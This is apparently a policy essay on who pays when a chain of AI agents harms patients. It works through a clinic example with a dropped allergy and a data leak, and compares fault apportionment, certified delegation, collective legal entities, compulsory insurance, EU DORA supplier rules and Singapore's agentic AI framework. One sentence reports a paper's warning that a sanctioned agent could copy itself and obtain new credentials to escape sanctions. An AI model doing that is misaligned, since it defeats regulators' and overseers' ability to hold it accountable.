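*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault for harm from generative AI, combines this rule with one that reduces what victims recover if they were partly at fault. If the injured patient bore 10% of the fault for not mentioning the allergy, the most they could recover would fall from 500,000 to 450,000.

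The rule protects victims well but is hard on C. C could owe 200,000 for the leak, although it never dealt with D and couldn't have prevented it. C could try to recover the money from D, but patients are most likely to claim from C when D has no money. A model host that faced this risk in thousands of chains would raise its prices or refuse customers who use small suppliers.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite approach, in which a register would record who controls each layer of an AI system, from the computers to the records of what the system did. Whoever controls the layer where a failure occurred would be liable for it. This rule suits the leak, which happened on D's server. The missing allergy is harder to assign to one layer, because C's model dropped it and B's service let the mistake through. A patient who sued the wrong company, or the right one after it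 had gone bankrupt, would get nothing.

### Certified delegation

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) consider agents that work inside a user's account on another company's platform. For example, A's agent might log in to a hospital's portal with the clinic's account to collect letters. A has little reason to invest in working with the portal if the hospital can block any agent it likes, but letting the clinic admit any agent would put part of the risk on the hospital and other patients. Zhang and Xu propose requiring the hospital to admit certified agents and allowing it to refuse the rest.

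They would place responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent, monitor or control each risk.

| Party | In this example | What it would answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | A | Acting beyond the user's permission, unsafe automation, privacy breaches by the agent, missing logs |
| Host platform | The hospital | Careless login security, blocking certified agents unfairly |
| Account holder | The clinic | Knowingly authorising a malicious agent, fraudulent instructions, overriding required warnings |
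| Certifier | An independent auditor | Grossly negligent or corrupt reviews |

High-risk providers might also have to buy insurance or post a bond before certification, in case a company that has control lacks the money to pay damages.

Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their economic model, whose main result concerns investment, does not produce a unique liability rule. In a simulation loosely based on AI-assisted shopping, certification cut wasted value from 20.2% under platform control to 9.6%. Extra investment accounted for $3.73 billion of the improvement and lower risk for only $0.05 billion. The dollar amounts are illustrative, but the difference suggests that the main argument for certification is that it opens up access to platforms.

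The scheme also accounts for only one agent provider. If A's agent passes a letter to B, and B passes it to C and D, a court must still decide which of them was best placed to prevent the harm. In the case of the missing allergy, the principle would probably lead to a dispute between B and the doctor, since either could have caught the error. Zhang and Xu note that certification has risks too, since large companies may capture the certifier or strict standards may keep small competitors out.

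### A group of agents as one legal entity

Sometimes no single agent is clearly at fault. One might shorten a letter, another translate an ambiguous phrase, and a third drop the phrase because it looked unimportant. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, point out that company law already handles collective action by holding the firm liable as a single entity, rather than its individual employees. They suggest creating similar legal and technical structures for groups of agents. A patient could then claim from the group without proving which member made the mistake.

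This would suit companies that work together regularly. A, B and C could form a joint company for medical translation, give it capital and insure it. It would work badly for an open chain, because a company has assets, an address and a list of owners, while the group that handled the patient's letter may have existed for a few seconds and had none of these. Requiring the group's members to contribute money would still leave open who has to contribute.

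A separate entity might even leave victims worse off. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that a slave managed and that capped what the owner owed. It proposes a digital version that would require agents to have registered capital or insurance. If the clinic's chain had a fund of 50,000 and liability was capped at that amount, patients with losses of 200,000 would be 150,000 short, and the companies behind the agents would owe nothing more.

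The same paper warns that an agent under sanction could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a "phoenix company" leave its debts behind and start again under another name. *The Civilization Framework* adds that an earlier proposal to give electronic agents legal personhood was abandoned after experts broadly opposed it.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance addresses the judgment-proof problem. In one model in *The Agent Economy*, every agent must have liability cover. The insurer pays the victim, then tries to recover the payment from the agent's sponsor, its auditors or money the agent has put up as collateral. The paper recommends relying on sponsors at first and moving gradually towards insurance and collateral.

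Insurers would also have a reason to prevent harm. According to *Distributional AGI Safety*, they could charge riskier agents more and refuse to cover those without proper controls, which would keep those agents out of the market. If D spent 1,000 to secure its server and its premium fell by 1,500 as a result, it would save 500, even though it could never afford to compensate the patients.

Collateral works less well for harms like these. Tomašev and colleagues (2026) propose that a subcontractor put money into escrow before starting work and lose it if a client successfully challenges the result within a set period. But D earns very little for converting a letter and could hardly put up 200,000 each time. A leak may also be discovered months after D gets its money back. Their scheme would then lower D's reputation score, but that matters little if D can return under a new name.

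The strongest objection to compulsory insurance is that insurers may be unable or unwilling to price the risk. They depend on claims being largely independent, like house fires in different towns. If C's model began omitting allergies after an update, every vendor using it could face claims in the same month. Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying on a few underlying models creates this kind of single point of failure.

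In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Insurers at Lloyd's of London, by contrast, began covering mistakes by AI tools in 2025 through a company called Armilla. That policy pays if a tool performs worse than expected, so it might not cover a lost allergy if the tool's error rate was normal. The clinic and its vendors would each have to check their own policies for such exclusions and conditions.

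### DORA's register of suppliers

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU already follow rules written for long chains of technology suppliers. These rules, in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), have applied since January 2025. They are meant to keep the firms' services running, not to compensate customers.

Each firm must keep a register of its technology suppliers. The register's rules, reproduced in Glama's *DORA ITS register templates*, rank suppliers by their distance from the firm. A direct supplier is always rank 1, and a subcontractor has a higher number. If the clinic were a bank, A would be rank 1, B would normally be rank 2, and C and D rank 3. National supervisors must send the registers to the EU's supervisors every year, according to the EBA, the EU's banking authority.

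The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) sets out the detailed rules on subcontracting, which apply only to services that support a critical or important function. Before signing with A, the bank must decide whether A may subcontract at all. It must also check that A can assess a subcontractor's finances as well as its technical ability. Such an assessment might have revealed D's lack of money.

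The contract must then make A responsible for its subcontractors' services and require it to monitor them. It must also provide for subcontractors to give the bank and its supervisors the same rights of access, inspection and audit that A gives them. If A plans a material change to its subcontractors, it must notify the bank and wait until the bank approves or the notice period ends without an objection. The bank may reserve the right to end the contract if A goes ahead despite an objection. These terms do not reduce the bank's responsibility to its regulators.

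These rules make it hard for an agent to pick a file converter in the middle of a critical task, because the bank would have to approve a list of converters in advance. A large bank could manage this, but a clinic with two doctors could not run such a system without help. Even for banks, the EU limited what it would require. Bauer Group's *RTS (EU) 2025/532* reports that the Commission rejected an earlier draft because its article on monitoring the subcontracting chain exceeded the powers granted by DORA.

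DORA also gives supervisors direct oversight of suppliers they designate as critical. They make that decision based on financial firms' reliance on a supplier, both directly and through subcontractors. C could therefore come under oversight even if no bank had signed a contract with it. Financial firms may use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation, which gives supervisors a local company to deal with.

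ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that in November 2025 the EU's supervisors used the registers to choose the first critical suppliers. HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA* reports that 19 companies are on the list. Such oversight could reveal that hundreds of banks depend on the same model host, but it would never cover a lone developer like D, who would have to depend on checks by A and B.

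### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, launched a national framework for agents at Davos in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. The current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, dates from May and incorporates comments from more than 60 companies.

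Under the framework, organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, "remain accountable for the agents' actions", which suggests that the clinic is accountable here. The framework also distinguishes model developers, platform providers, toolmakers, system providers, deployers and users, and notes that one company may have several of these roles.

IMDA advises an organisation deploying agents to cover security, performance and data protection in its contracts with outside companies, and to reconsider whether it can tolerate the risk if the contracts leave gaps. The organisation should also ask suppliers for logs of tool calls and a separate identity for each agent. If a supplier can't provide them, the organisation should look for an alternative or give the agent less sensitive data.

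In one of the framework's case studies, the drug company MSD by default confines the agents in its vendors' products to each vendor's own system, because their behavior across several platforms may not have been fully tested. A similar restriction would have stopped B's agent from sending letters to D, whether or not anyone had settled who would pay for a leak.

Under the framework, a human should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as healthcare decisions, before the agent takes them. To keep people from approving requests without checking them, it suggests keeping requests short and requiring written reasons in high-risk cases. It also suggests monitoring how quickly people respond and how often they overrule the agent, since someone who approves every request within seconds is probably not checking.

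Accountability in this sense means that an organisation must manage its agents properly and be able to answer for them. The framework is guidance, so it gives the patients no new right to compensation and does not divide a loss between the clinic and A. Following its advice on contracts also takes more bargaining power than a small clinic usually has.

### Four rules applied to the clinic

Suppose lawmakers extended each rule to translation errors as well as leaks. As in the earlier contract example, A's liability to the clinic is capped at 30,000 and B's liability to A at 10,000, while C and D accept no liability. A GDPR-style law overrides these limits. At the firebreak, A has waived its cap and promised to cover patients directly. For the missing allergy, a court assigns 40% of the fault to the clinic, 40% to B, and 10% each to A and C.

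| Rule | Harm | Who pays the victim first | Who bears the cost in the end | Who has most reason to take care | If D has vanished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA style | Leak | Nobody | Patients 200,000; B and D may also owe penalties | B and D | The regulator can penalise only B |
| HIPAA style | Missing allergy | Nobody | Patient 500,000; B and perhaps C may also owe penalties | B, perhaps C | No change |
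| GDPR style | Leak | Probably the clinic | D 140,000, B 40,000, A 20,000 | D, then B | The clinic, A or B must cover D's 140,000 |
| GDPR style | Missing allergy | Probably the clinic | Clinic 200,000, B 200,000, A 50,000, C 50,000 | Clinic and B | No change |
| Firebreak at A | Leak | A | A 190,000, B 10,000 | A | No change |
| Firebreak at A | Missing allergy | A, and the clinic for its doctor's share | A 290,000, clinic 200,000, B 10,000 | A and the clinic | No change |
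| Strict liability of the clinic | Leak | Clinic | Clinic 170,000, A 20,000, B 10,000 | Clinic | No change |
| Strict liability of the clinic | Missing allergy | Clinic | Clinic 470,000, A 20,000, B 10,000 | Clinic | No change |

D's disappearance changes how compensation is divided only under the GDPR-style rule, the only one of the four that makes D compensate anyone. Under the firebreak and strict liability, D was already excused when B accepted its disclaimer. The patients are safer, but D has no financial reason to secure its server unless a regulator can also penalise it.

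The firebreak puts most of the cost on A, which can restrict its agent to safe services and charge every customer a little more. But it depends heavily on A staying solvent. If A served 700 clinics and each suffered the same leak, A would owe 140 million. The firebreak also gives A a strong reason to renegotiate B's liability cap. If B accepted liability of up to 200,000 and could pay it, B would bear the whole cost of the clinic's leak, which makes sense because B chose D.

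Holding the clinic strictly liable makes more sense for the missing allergy than for the leak. The doctor can ask about allergies in a few seconds, but nobody at the clinic can secure a server that belongs to a company they have never heard of. Under this rule the clinic would still bear 170,000 of the loss from the leak.

C's model left out the allergy, but C contributes to the patient's compensation only under the GDPR-style rule, which makes it pay just 50,000 of the 500,000.
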